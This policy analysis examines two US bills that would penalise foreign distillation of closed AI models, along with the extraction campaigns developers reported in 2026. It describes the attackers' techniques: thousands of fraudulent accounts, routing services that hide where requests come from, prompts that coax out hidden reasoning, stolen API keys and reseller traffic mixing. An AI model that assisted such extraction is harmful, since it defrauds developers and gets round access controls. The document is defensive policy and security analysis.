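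- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
- It violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

Suppose the Shanghai company registers with a false US address, collects 200,000 answers and trains a model on them. If the owner bars Chinese customers and forbids training on its model's outputs, the company has evaded the geographic restriction, lied about its identity and broken the training ban. If it uses the same account only to translate invoices, it has still done the first two, but this is not an attack because it has no training purpose.

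The first two conditions concern how the customer got access, but the third can apply even to a customer who got access honestly. Under the third condition, a startup in Toronto would be committing an attack if it opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and respected every access control, but then trained a model on the answers when the terms forbid it.

The third condition is therefore a training-use ban, and the model's owner decides what it covers. The startup can train on the answers if the owner's terms allow it. If the terms forbid only the training of rival chatbots, the startup can still use the answers to build a spam filter. If they forbid all training, building the spam filter also counts as an attack.

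The ban has gaps, however. The House text refers to "such querying", but a startup that bought a set of answers from a broker has not queried the model itself, and may never have agreed to the owner's terms. Commerce could still put a startup that "directed" the broker's queries on the public list, but probably not one that only bought existing answers. The BLADE Act instead refers to "such extraction", which more easily covers training on answers that someone else collected, though a buyer who never accepted the terms could still argue that it had not violated them.

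A similar problem arises if the Toronto startup collected answers for a help desk and decided a year later to train on them, because it had no training purpose when it sent the prompts. The later training breaches the terms, but it probably does not make the earlier querying an attack. BLADE's wording again gives the government a better argument, because the startup arguably extracts the capabilities only when it trains.

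The definition is broad enough to cover less obvious kinds of distillation. For example, a developer that has a US model grade a student model's attempts is using the US model's outputs to improve another model, even if it receives only the word "correct" each time. The word "interactions" leaves little doubt that the definition covers this case.

Both bills protect any closed model with a US owner, whatever its size or ability. The owner must keep the weights or other essential technical information private and offer access through an API or a similar interface under its own terms. A small company's customer-service bot qualifies, as does Claude Fable 5. Neither bill covers open models, so anyone may distill one without risking either bill's penalties.

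The bills' statements of purpose describe the problem less carefully. Both list weights and architectures as examples of the "model capabilities" that attackers acquire, but distillation gives the attacker neither. A lawyer for an accused company might cite the passage to argue for a narrow definition, but that argument looks weak because so much of the House bill concerns querying.

### How officials could infer the purpose

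A provider can count prompts, but it can't see why the customer sent them. Both bills let officials infer the purpose from the "totality of circumstances" and name four kinds of evidence:

- the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the activity
- a concentration on specific abilities of the model
- coordinated use of multiple accounts
- a correlation with the development timeline of another model

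A help desk and a distillation campaign might each send 200,000 prompts. The help desk's prompts would probably arrive during business hours over many months and concern its company's products. The campaign might send its prompts, nearly all about coding, from 300 accounts in a week, shortly before a rival released a coding model. None of these facts proves much alone, but together they would make training a likely explanation.

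Some harmless customers would look much the same. A company that tests AI models sends large batches of structured prompts on particular skills, often just after a release, and may use several accounts. If it does not train models, it can credibly deny copying. If it does, it may be impossible to tell from the logs alone whether the prompts were for testing or training.

The inference covers only the customer's purpose, so officials would still have to show that the customer evaded a control, used false credentials or violated the terms. Neither bill sets a standard of proof for any of this or requires evidence that a student model learned from the answers, which is much harder to establish. An attack is complete once someone has extracted the capabilities for a forbidden purpose, even if the training fails.

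Both bills exclude training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's express permission. They also exclude training within a "permitted exception", which neither bill explains. These exclusions protect ordinary commercial distillation, such as through the custom-model services that OpenAI sells.

It also gives private companies a power that export law normally reserves to the government. If a US developer allowed a Chinese company to distill its best model, the Chinese company would not be committing an attack under either bill. Under the EAR, BIS decides whether a controlled item may be exported, regardless of the seller's consent. The developer would still have to follow other export controls, including those on military intelligence, but these would not stop an ordinary commercial deal for uncontrolled answers. Allowing distillation with the developer's consent fits the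 aim of protecting US developers from theft better than the aim of keeping Chinese companies from gaining the abilities of US models.

### Who is covered

Most of the House bill's consequences apply to an "entity of concern". This means a foreign person or company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, has its ultimate parent there, or acts under the direction of such a company. The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia. The committee's version would let Commerce add others from Country Group D:5.

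Any other foreign person becomes an entity of concern by carrying out or attempting an attack, so the Toronto startup qualifies despite having no link to China. The wording is in the present tense ("is conducting or attempting to conduct"), so a startup that finished its copying last year might argue that it no longer qualifies. A Chinese company could not make that argument, because the location of its headquarters is enough to qualify it.

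A foreign person is anyone who is not a "United States person". The House bill doesn't define that term, but in the BLADE Act it includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and "any person located in the United States". The BLADE Act therefore doesn't cover a Chinese engineer who distills Claude while in California, or a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary, although Commerce could still identify the parent company if it had directed the work. But an American developer's Irish subsidiary could be a person of concern if it distilled a competitor's model from Dublin.

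Both bills also cover "fraudulent account network providers", which are foreign sellers, brokers or other suppliers who knowingly help entities of concern use a closed model that its owner bars them from using because of their location. Everyone located in China or Russia is an entity of concern unless they count as a United States person. A foreign reseller who knowingly sells a student in Moscow an account for such a model would therefore meet the definition, even if the student only uses it for homework and doesn't train anything. An exception protects services that hide or change a user's location so that people in these countries can reach the internet for free expression.

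In effect, this part of the bills backs an access ban, and the model's owner sets this ban too. If the owner stopped excluding Russian customers, this part would no longer cover the reseller's business in Moscow.

The provisions on resellers are inconsistent. Commerce's first assessment must determine which entities of concern are selling accounts, so it would leave out an independent reseller in Singapore that is not itself attacking a model. The later, routine assessments have no such limit. The House bill's Entity List vote could therefore include that reseller if it had facilitated an attack, but the House bill's sanctions and both of BLADE's penalties could not.

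### From the assessment to the penalties

Under the House bill, Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to complete its first assessment, working with the other agencies that help set export policy. It would have to identify attackers and resellers, estimate the number of attempted attacks in the previous two years, and examine ways of detecting them. Thirty days later, it would have to send Congress a report and publish a guide to good defenses. Annual updates would follow for three years. Developers could report attacks to Commerce in confidence but would not have to.

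Commerce would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. Names could stay on the department's website for up to five years. The list would have no legal effect of its own, though a cloud company or an investor might well avoid doing business with anyone on it. Resellers would appear on it only if they had conducted or directed attacks themselves.

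The accused may have trouble responding because Commerce could not publish a developer's confidential information without permission, and the logs that show an attack are likely to be confidential. Neither bill gives a company on the public list a hearing or a way to get off it.

By the 210th day, the End-User Review Committee, the group of agencies that decides who goes on the Entity List, would decide by majority vote whether to add the attackers and the resellers that had helped them. The vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment is complete, which excludes the campaigns of early 2026. If Commerce used its full 180 days for the assessment, the committee would be voting on about 30 days of conduct.

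BIS could still list those earlier attackers under its existing powers. The House bill mostly adds a deadline and another reason for listing. Unlike the reason in BIS's May 2025 guidance, this one does not depend on a link to weapons or military intelligence.

The President could go further and use IEEPA to block the property of any entity of concern that Commerce had identified. This power does cover attacks from before the assessment. Americans could no longer do business with a blocked entity, and anyone who violated the sanctions would face IEEPA's civil and criminal penalties. The House bill makes exceptions for humanitarian aid, intelligence and law enforcement work, and US obligations to the United Nations.

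The effects might be small. In its May 28 cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office predicted that the committee's version would lead officials to deny more export licenses but affect "very few additional people and entities". It expected the work to require the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost about $7 million a year. Five people could maintain a list and write reports, but they could hardly investigate many foreign laboratories, so Commerce would depend heavily on what developers chose to tell it.

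### Would the Entity List stop the queries?

If BIS put the Shanghai company on the Entity List, an American supplier would need a license to send it a server. A US developer might also need a license to keep answering the company's prompts, depending on how the dispute over the June order is resolved.

If access to a hosted model is an export, as Lutnick wrote in his letter, adding the company to the Entity List would cut off its API account. But BIS concluded in its 2014 opinion that letting a foreign customer use software on a US server is not an export of that software. On that view, the company could be listed for distilling a US model and still lawfully use that model as a customer.

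The House bill does not settle this. It takes its definitions of "export", "reexport", "in-country transfer" and "item" from ECRA, but no operative clause uses the terms. The definitions may be left over from an earlier draft. The BLADE Act omits them.

The gap is limited because a program written by a model is itself an item, and for many listed parties the license requirement covers even EAR99 items. Such a company could ask a US model for a wedding speech without a license, but the developer would need one to send it a working inventory program.

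Few developers would try to sort the answers, because civil liability for unlicensed exports is strict, coding is one of the main uses of these models, and code is among the most useful material for distillation. A developer that knew its customer was listed would probably close the account. The Entity List would then stop the queries in practice, without Commerce having to show that access is an export. It would not stop a listed company that used someone else's account.

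Congress could close the gap completely by passing the Remote Access Security Act, if the House version covers hosted models. Blocking sanctions would also largely close it, because they apply to almost all transactions and would stop a US developer from taking the company's money. The developer or its customer might invoke the Berman Amendment, IEEPA's exemption for information, because both bills rely on IEEPA and neither sets the exemption aside. Treasury's rule on material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal would favor the government here too. Neither bill waives IEEPA's requirement of a declared national emergency, so the President would need to declare a new one or use an existing one that fits.

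### How the BLADE Act differs

Senators Bill Hagerty, Andy Kim, Tim Scott and Catherine Cortez Masto, two Republicans and two Democrats, took most of their bill's text from the House bill. The Senate bill's definition of an attack is nearly identical, but its penalties are much tougher.

| | House bill, as approved in committee | BLADE Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| What must break a rule | The "querying" | The "extraction" |
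| Whose terms count | The owner's or an authorized provider's | The owner's |
| Evidence of purpose | Four kinds of circumstances | The same four |
| Training with the owner's permission | Excluded | Excluded |
| United States person | Undefined | Includes anyone located in the United States |
| Public list | Attackers from the past year, published for up to five years | Attackers from the past year, with no limit on publication |
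| Entity List | A committee votes on those found after the first assessment | BIS must add all attackers, and resellers that helped them, if they are persons of concern |
| Related companies | Affiliates, by 50 percent ownership | Subsidiaries, by 50 percent ownership |
| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
| Waiver | None needed | Allowed if the President certifies that it is in the national interest |

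The bills differ over whose terms count, which matters when customers reach a model through a cloud company. If the cloud company forbade training on the model's answers and the developer's terms didn't mention it, a customer that did so could be an attacker under the House bill, but would not be one under BLADE on this ground.

The bills treat related companies differently, which the senators may not have intended. The House bill's term "affiliate" can include a parent company, so if a small subsidiary carried out an attack, the committee could vote to list its parent too. BLADE's automatic listing covers only the attacker's subsidiaries. To list the parent, BIS would have to identify it as an attacker in its own right or use its other powers.

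BLADE's main change is to make discretionary measures mandatory. The heading of its Entity List clause still refers to "consideration", but the text requires BIS to add, without a vote, every attacker that the assessments identify, including those from before the law. The President must also block the property of each person of concern that Commerce has identified.

That last duty extends to resellers, whether or not any of their customers trained a model. If Commerce found that a shop in Shenzhen was selling accounts to people who wanted help with their English, the President would have to impose full blocking sanctions on the shop or send Congress a written waiver giving reasons. The national-interest standard for a waiver is easy to meet, so a President who wanted to spare someone could do so. But only part of a waiver can be classified, so granting one would do the President some political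 harm.

Mandatory penalties are meant to prevent an administration from trading enforcement away in negotiations with China. But they would treat the Toronto startup with its spam filter the same as a state-backed laboratory with thousands of false accounts. The House bill's optional penalties suit such a broad definition better. If the Senate wants automatic sanctions, it should probably limit them to large campaigns or to attackers that used false identities.

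### Terms of service as a legal standard

Both bills would impose federal penalties for conduct that a private company has chosen to forbid. Developers can change their terms at any time, so a foreign customer's normal practice could come to count as an attack. Two customers who did the same thing with different models could end up in different legal positions because one developer's terms were stricter.

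Developers also have commercial reasons to forbid training on their models' outputs. A clause against building competing products protects the developer's sales whether or not it protects national security, and the bills do not distinguish between the two cases. Commerce and the Treasury could therefore end up helping US developers keep out foreign competitors, including those from allied countries.

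The main defense of this approach is that only permission separates an attack from ordinary business. If Congress ignored permission, it would have to list every acceptable kind of distillation, and the list would soon be out of date. Customers have also agreed to the terms, so they have more warning than most people have of a federal regulation. The terms must prohibit training "specifically", so a vague clause against misuse would not be enough.

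Removing the third condition would not solve the problem either. The owner also chooses the geographic restrictions and identity checks in the first condition, and the rules on who may hold an account. If a developer asked for no identification and excluded no country, the government would have very little to enforce.

It is reasonable to exempt a company from sanctions for distillation if it has the developer's consent, but less reasonable to impose them for a breach of contract alone when the model is weak, the copying is minor and the customer is in Canada. Congress could keep the definition and add a test for the government to apply, such as a minimum level of ability for the model or a serious risk to national security. The Remote Access Security Act already includes a test of the second kind.

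Another approach would be to treat the copying as trade secret theft. In a follow-up to its March memo, IAPS proposes a clause under which entities that Commerce identified would be "deemed" to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. This would make it easier to sanction them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022.

Because the clause uses the word "deemed", the government would not have to prove that distillation takes a trade secret. A court might doubt that it does, since a trade secret has to be secret and developers sell their models' answers to millions of people. The weights are secret, but the developer of the student model never learns them. The proposed wording would also cover resellers, including one whose customers only wanted help with homework.

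### Effects on research

Academic researchers often train small models on the answers of large ones, as Microsoft Research did with GPT-5-Chat. American researchers face little risk from either bill, because the penalties apply to foreigners. A university laboratory in Toronto or Zurich that did the same work in violation of the developer's terms would count as an attacker. Under BLADE, if Commerce identified the university, BIS would have to put it on the Entity List, and the President would have to block its property or issue a waiver.

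Nobody in Congress seems to want to punish university researchers. Both bills describe authorized training as a "legitimate research method", and a researcher can ask the developer for permission. Commerce would also have little reason to spend its small staff on university projects. It would have just as little reason to pursue most people who train on text from the web, which now contains many chatbot answers, because they have not queried a model or evaded any controls.

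Permission protects research less well when the results might embarrass the developer. Suppose a Swiss group wants to train a model on Claude's answers to test whether hidden biases pass from Claude to the new model. Anthropic could refuse permission and, if the group went ahead, report it to the Commerce Department. An exception for published, noncommercial research would remove this risk with little harm to security. A hostile laboratory might try to claim the exception, but it could not easily do so while keeping its work secret or selling the resulting model.

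### Would the penalties deter anyone?

Representative John Moolenaar, the House bill's cosponsor, says he wants a law that "restricts China's access to technology through distillation" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that distillation is a loophole in chip controls because Chinese companies can copy US models instead of training their own.

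This argument is hard to reconcile with using the Entity List as a punishment. If distillation is attractive because it needs fewer chips, making chips harder to buy is a weak response. Chinese companies also already need a license for the most advanced chips, so the listing would mostly add difficulty in buying ordinary US software, parts and equipment.

IAPS sees a closer connection, since attackers need chips to turn the answers into a competing model and to serve it to customers. This is true for large student models and for reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of computing power, but much less so for small student models like those in the Microsoft Research experiment, which need very little.

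Blocking sanctions are a stronger threat. A large Chinese technology company could lose its foreign customers, dollar accounts and American investors because one laboratory copied a model. A small laboratory that sells only in China has little to lose, and it could use a new company for each campaign. Officials might need months to connect the new company with the old one. By then the student model would exist, and if its developer had published the weights, nobody could recall them.

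The severity of the threat may also make it less effective, since a President might hesitate to block one of China's largest companies and damage American businesses and relations with Beijing. The House bill would let the President decline to act without explanation, while BLADE would require a waiver, which would at least make the decision visible to Congress.

IAPS supports the House bill but wants it to do more. In its memo, IAPS asks Commerce to study whether antitrust and privacy law prevent developers from warning one another about suspicious customers. Such warnings matter because an attacker can spread its queries over several developers so that none of them sees the whole pattern. IAPS also wants the government to have clear authority to share developers' reports internally, since the officials who decide on sanctions may otherwise not see the evidence. Finally, it wants Commerce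 to update its findings at least once a year for five years, instead of once a year for three.

It would also bar federal agencies from using any model developed by an entity of concern, with exemptions for national security and research. Because every company headquartered in China is an entity of concern, this would exclude all Chinese models. There may be good security reasons for such a rule, but it would not deter distillation, since a Chinese developer would be excluded whether or not it had copied a model.

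The White House has been less specific than either bill about penalties and the legal powers for imposing them. On April 23, the day after the committee's vote, its Office of Science and Technology Policy promised in a memorandum to share information with developers and explore ways to hold attackers accountable. According to IAPS, the memorandum did not name the legal powers that the government would use.

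### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. After the committee's vote, Huizenga tried to attach his bill to a larger one, apparently the House's draft of the annual defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 16, would add the committee's version as a new Division E. The House passed the defense bill on July 22, but it is unclear whether members voted on his amendment.

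Congress considers the defense bill essential and passes one every year, so sponsors often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. By July, lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures aimed at China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and is one of BLADE's sponsors, gave the last approval needed for three such bills on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes them as chip-export bills, which suggests that neither extraction bill was among them.

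The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on December 8. The text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions. Division E now covers the State Department, and none of the nine is named after Huizenga's act. The act's provisions could still be in another division, most plausibly the last, "Other Matters". If they are not, both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

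## Enforcing an access ban: the distillation campaigns reported in 2026

While Congress considered these bills, US developers were already enforcing their own access bans. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and OpenAI also restricts access. Both companies reported in 2026 that Chinese laboratories had been getting access despite these restrictions. A legal ban would have to stop the same laboratories and would rely largely on the same checks.

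### What the developers disclosed

On February 12, Google and OpenAI both reported attempts to copy their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning instead of the summary that users normally see. Google says it recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name the attackers, but it had seen similar attempts by researchers and private companies around the world. A ban that covered only China and Russia would not have applied to all of these groups.

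OpenAI's report was a memo to the House committee on competition with China. According to The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees get around its access restrictions through third-party routing services that hid the source of their requests, and the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. The memo also described networks of unauthorized resellers and suggested that OpenAI's efforts to block distillation had not stopped it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*.

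On February 23, Anthropic gave more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek used Claude in several ways, including to grade answers and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

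The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. The number must have varied widely between accounts, and Anthropic did not say how long the accounts lasted. But a programmer who sends 30 prompts every working day would reach 670 in about a month, so many of the accounts may not have stood out by volume. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers.

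The campaigns grew after February. In a June 10 letter to two senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory of using almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). That is about 26 exchanges a day per account, if all the accounts were active throughout.

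By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories based in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) puts Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges from May through July, which partly overlaps with the period in the June letter. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. That rate is much easier to notice, although automated coding tools can also send hundreds of requests a day for a single programmer. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the laboratories were buying access from the same suppliers.

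The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and concluded that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025. But their list of the US models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

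### The replies and the White House memorandum

The accused companies have given few direct answers. None of the three laboratories that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to the paper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China also rejected US claims in July that Moonshot had stolen Anthropic's technology, saying its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot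 AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees, but that does not address the charge of using thousands of false accounts. The evidence for that charge is mostly in the developers' private logs, which outsiders can't check, and the developers have a commercial interest in restricting their competitors. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that DeepSeek had gotten around their restrictions, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms.

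The White House first responded on April 23 with a memorandum known as NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), officials promised to share information with US developers about foreign distillation attempts, including "the tactics employed and actors involved". They would also develop best practices with industry and help companies coordinate their defenses. The memorandum did not name any companies, according to Defense One (2026). The next day, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

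None of these commitments requires a provider to turn a customer away. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5 went a little further by requiring agencies to partner with companies against malicious distillation. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions.

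### What a legal ban would add

Anthropic's terms already barred the laboratories it accused, including DeepSeek, from using Claude. A law against serving DeepSeek would leave that ban in place but change the consequences of breaking it and how hard providers have to work to enforce it.

Much of this conduct is probably illegal already, so tougher penalties would add less than they might seem to. CNAS points out that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But the people responsible are hard to catch. When Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models in December 2024, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. IAPS argues that the laboratories presumably knew they were breaking the providers' terms and went ahead because they expected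 the consequences to be trivial. If so, sanctions could deter the large laboratories, but only if officials can connect the fraudulent accounts to them.

New duties for providers would probably make more difference. Anthropic loses business to its imitators, so it has a strong reason to look for them. Cloud companies that sell access to many developers' models have less reason, since they profit whichever model is ahead. Routing services, which let customers reach many companies' models through a single API, earn more as traffic grows. A law could require all of them to identify their customers. It would also stop a developer from relaxing its policy when business was slow or making an exception for one large Chinese customer.

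CNAS proposes a narrower ban, in which the President would use IEEPA to prohibit US companies from providing AI inference to foreign companies named by the government, without blocking all of those companies' property. A list of names would be much easier to check than the nationality of every user, and ordinary people in China would not be on it. But the list alone would not reveal when a listed company buys access through someone else, which is how most of these campaigns worked.

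The campaigns do not prove that access bans are useless, because developers can count only the campaigns they detect, and nobody knows how many companies gave up or paid more because of the restrictions. CNAS found a Chinese reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, so account closures evidently cost these businesses some money, but not enough to put them out of business.

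### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic originally restricted access by location. Chinese companies could meet that test by opening accounts through subsidiaries in other countries, so in September 2025 Anthropic added a test based on ownership. It now refuses any company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its services, such as China. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Tokyo is therefore excluded along with its parent. This private access ban applies whether the subsidiary wants to train a model or translate invoices.

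Anthropic's rule is closer to the headquarters test in the November chip rule than to Lutnick's June letter. A Chinese citizen who works for a French company in Paris may use Claude under Anthropic's rule, but could not have used Fable 5 under the letter. French staff at a French company with a Chinese majority owner may not use Claude, but a government test based only on personal nationality would not bar them.

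Providers that set a percentage threshold for ownership still have to decide how to count indirect stakes. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a startup in Toronto. The Beijing company controls both, but its economic share of the startup is only 36 percent. Small differences between thresholds also matter. BIS's own affiliates rule, which the agency suspended until November 2026, extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own by "50 percent or more", according to IAPS. A joint venture split equally between a listed Chinese company and a German one would meet BIS's threshold but fall just short of Anthropic's.

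### What a provider would have to check

The facts a provider needs depend on how lawmakers define the people they want to exclude. Some are much harder to establish than others.

| Fact to check | Possible evidence | What the check can miss | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Network, billing and phone details | Customers who connect through another country | Blocks some travelers and people who use privacy tools |
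| Nationality | Passport or residence permit | False documents, or a citizen who shares an account | The provider holds identity papers for millions of people |
| Ownership | Company registries and shareholder lists | Hidden owners and newly formed companies | Paperwork for small firms, and disclosure of private investors |
| The customer's own customers | Contracts, audits and usage logs | Resale that the customer conceals | Exposes other firms' clients and perhaps their prompts |

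A nationality check is the measure that burdens individuals most. Anthropic had no reliable way to do one in June, so it shut off two models for everyone. Suppose a provider with 10 million accounts asked for passports and 5 percent of its users left instead of sending one. It would lose 500,000 accounts, about 21 for each of the 24,000 that Anthropic called fraudulent. The fraudulent accounts might well remain, because their operators are used to supplying false identities.

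Stricter checks can also burden the people least able to meet them. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because attackers had exploited those routes most often. A graduate student or a two-person company may have more trouble proving who they are than a reseller that creates false identities as part of its business.

Resellers have used API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Identity checks can't detect this, because the account holder is who the provider thinks it is. The provider has to notice a change in how the account behaves, which requires keeping and analyzing records of how honest customers use its service.

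Checking a customer's own customers is the most difficult. Anthropic describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic often can't check this itself. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts and answers with the models' developers. A commercial routing service sends requests under its own credentials. It knows who its customer is, but CNAS notes that it has no obligation to tell the developer.

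A law could require the company that deals directly with the user to do the checking. That would help with US cloud companies and routing services, which officials can audit. It would do much less about foreign resellers that exist to get around the restrictions. Some companies also run routing software on their own computers, so there is no intermediary to ask.

Laboratories can also get a model's answers without access to the model. Anthropic says that resellers often save their customers' exchanges with US models, without the customers' knowledge, and sell them to laboratories for training. A laboratory that only buys saved exchanges has no account to close, so an access ban can affect it only by stopping its supplier. Anthropic also says that some laboratories secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the results. Those laboratories still use accounts, which a good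 check might find.

### How many honest customers would a test flag?

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when few accounts are illicit. If 24,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are illicit, an automatic test that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 22,800 illicit accounts and 99,760 legitimate ones. The total number of accounts and both accuracy figures are assumptions, because the providers don't publish theirs.

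| | Illicit accounts | Lawful accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22,800 | 99,760 | 122,560 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 9,876,240 | 9,877,440 |

Only about 19 percent of the flagged accounts are illicit. Catching every illicit account would hardly change that share, because nearly all the errors come from the lawful majority. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise the share to about 70 percent. A provider that wants to bother fewer honest customers should therefore reduce false alarms first.

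Staff could review each flagged account before closing it. At ten minutes per account, the review would take about 20,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. A large developer can afford this, but a small one may not be able to. Resellers would also replace many of the closed accounts before the review ended.

The calculation treats each account separately, which makes the task look harder than it is. If 300 accounts share a payment method and send versions of the same prompt, a reviewer can assess them together, and the group is much stronger evidence than any one account. Anthropic's detection systems look for such coordination. Resellers make it harder to detect by mixing a laboratory's requests with those of ordinary customers.

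The security agencies also recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Google says it already has defenses that can make a student model perform worse. Altering answers may work better against a determined attacker than closing its account, because the attacker doesn't know it has to open another. But with the test above, four out of five of the customers who got worse answers would be innocent, and unlike customers who lose an account, they wouldn't know they had a reason to complain. Providers should probably save this response for groups of accounts they have already investigated.

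### Who is liable for the accounts that slip through?

The test in the example misses 1,200 illicit accounts. If Congress banned providers from giving certain companies access, it would have to decide whether each of these accounts counted as a separate violation by the provider.

Under strict liability, a provider would be liable for the accounts it missed, even if it had been careful. Civil liability for unlicensed exports already works this way. ECRA allows a civil penalty of up to $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Even if each missed account counted as only one violation, the maximum would be at least $360 million. BIS would be unlikely to demand that much from a careful company that had been deceived, but the company's lawyers would have to plan for the possibility. The company might refuse any customer that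 looked risky, such as a new company in Singapore with investors it didn't recognize. Small providers might stop serving foreign customers altogether.

Strict liability does have one advantage. It rewards providers for finding better methods than officials had thought of, which matters against opponents who change tactics within a day.

A knowledge standard would make providers liable only for customers they knew to be illicit. BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, but a flag from the test above means only a 19 percent chance that the customer is illicit. A provider could legally keep serving a flagged account until it learned more. A provider that switched off its detector to avoid learning the facts would risk liability, but one that never built a good detector might not. The standard can also discourage cooperation, because every warning a provider accepts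 from the government or a competitor makes it harder to claim ignorance later.

Under a safe harbor, a provider would not be liable for the 1,200 accounts it missed if it had carried out specified checks, closed the accounts it identified and kept adequate records. This is the most predictable arrangement for small companies. However, providers would have little legal reason to do more than the minimum, and attackers could study the requirements. CNAS warns against describing detection methods in detail in public guidance for the same reason. The safe harbor could instead require a provider to have its methods tested in private.

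A knowledge standard with a safe harbor seems best for developers, because the attackers are deceiving them and they already have commercial reasons to resist. Cloud companies and routing services have weaker incentives, so the law should also give them a firm duty to know who their customers are. A reseller that advertises access to people whom the developer excludes should get no safe harbor, because its business is selling prohibited access.

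### Guidance from NIST and warnings between companies

A safe harbor needs a standard for adequate checks. The obvious agency to write one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. A House bill from October 2026 calls for NIST guidance against distillation, and IAPS had suggested a similar framework in March. The IAPS framework would cover access controls, monitoring, prevention and response, and would mainly help smaller model providers, cloud platforms and routing services that lack the expertise to design their own defenses. NIST's guidance is usually voluntary, so it would help willing companies get started but wouldn't force others to check their customers. It also wouldn't protect companies from liability unless Congress tied that protection to following the guidance.

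Providers would also catch more campaigns if they warned one another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but uncertainty about antitrust law has limited how much they exchange, according to a Bloomberg report that Just Security cites. If the three companies agreed to refuse the same startup, for example, it could accuse them of conspiring to keep out a competitor. Just Security expects that courts would usually allow narrow sharing of security information after weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. But each case would need its own legal analysis, and a reseller can move to another provider in minutes.

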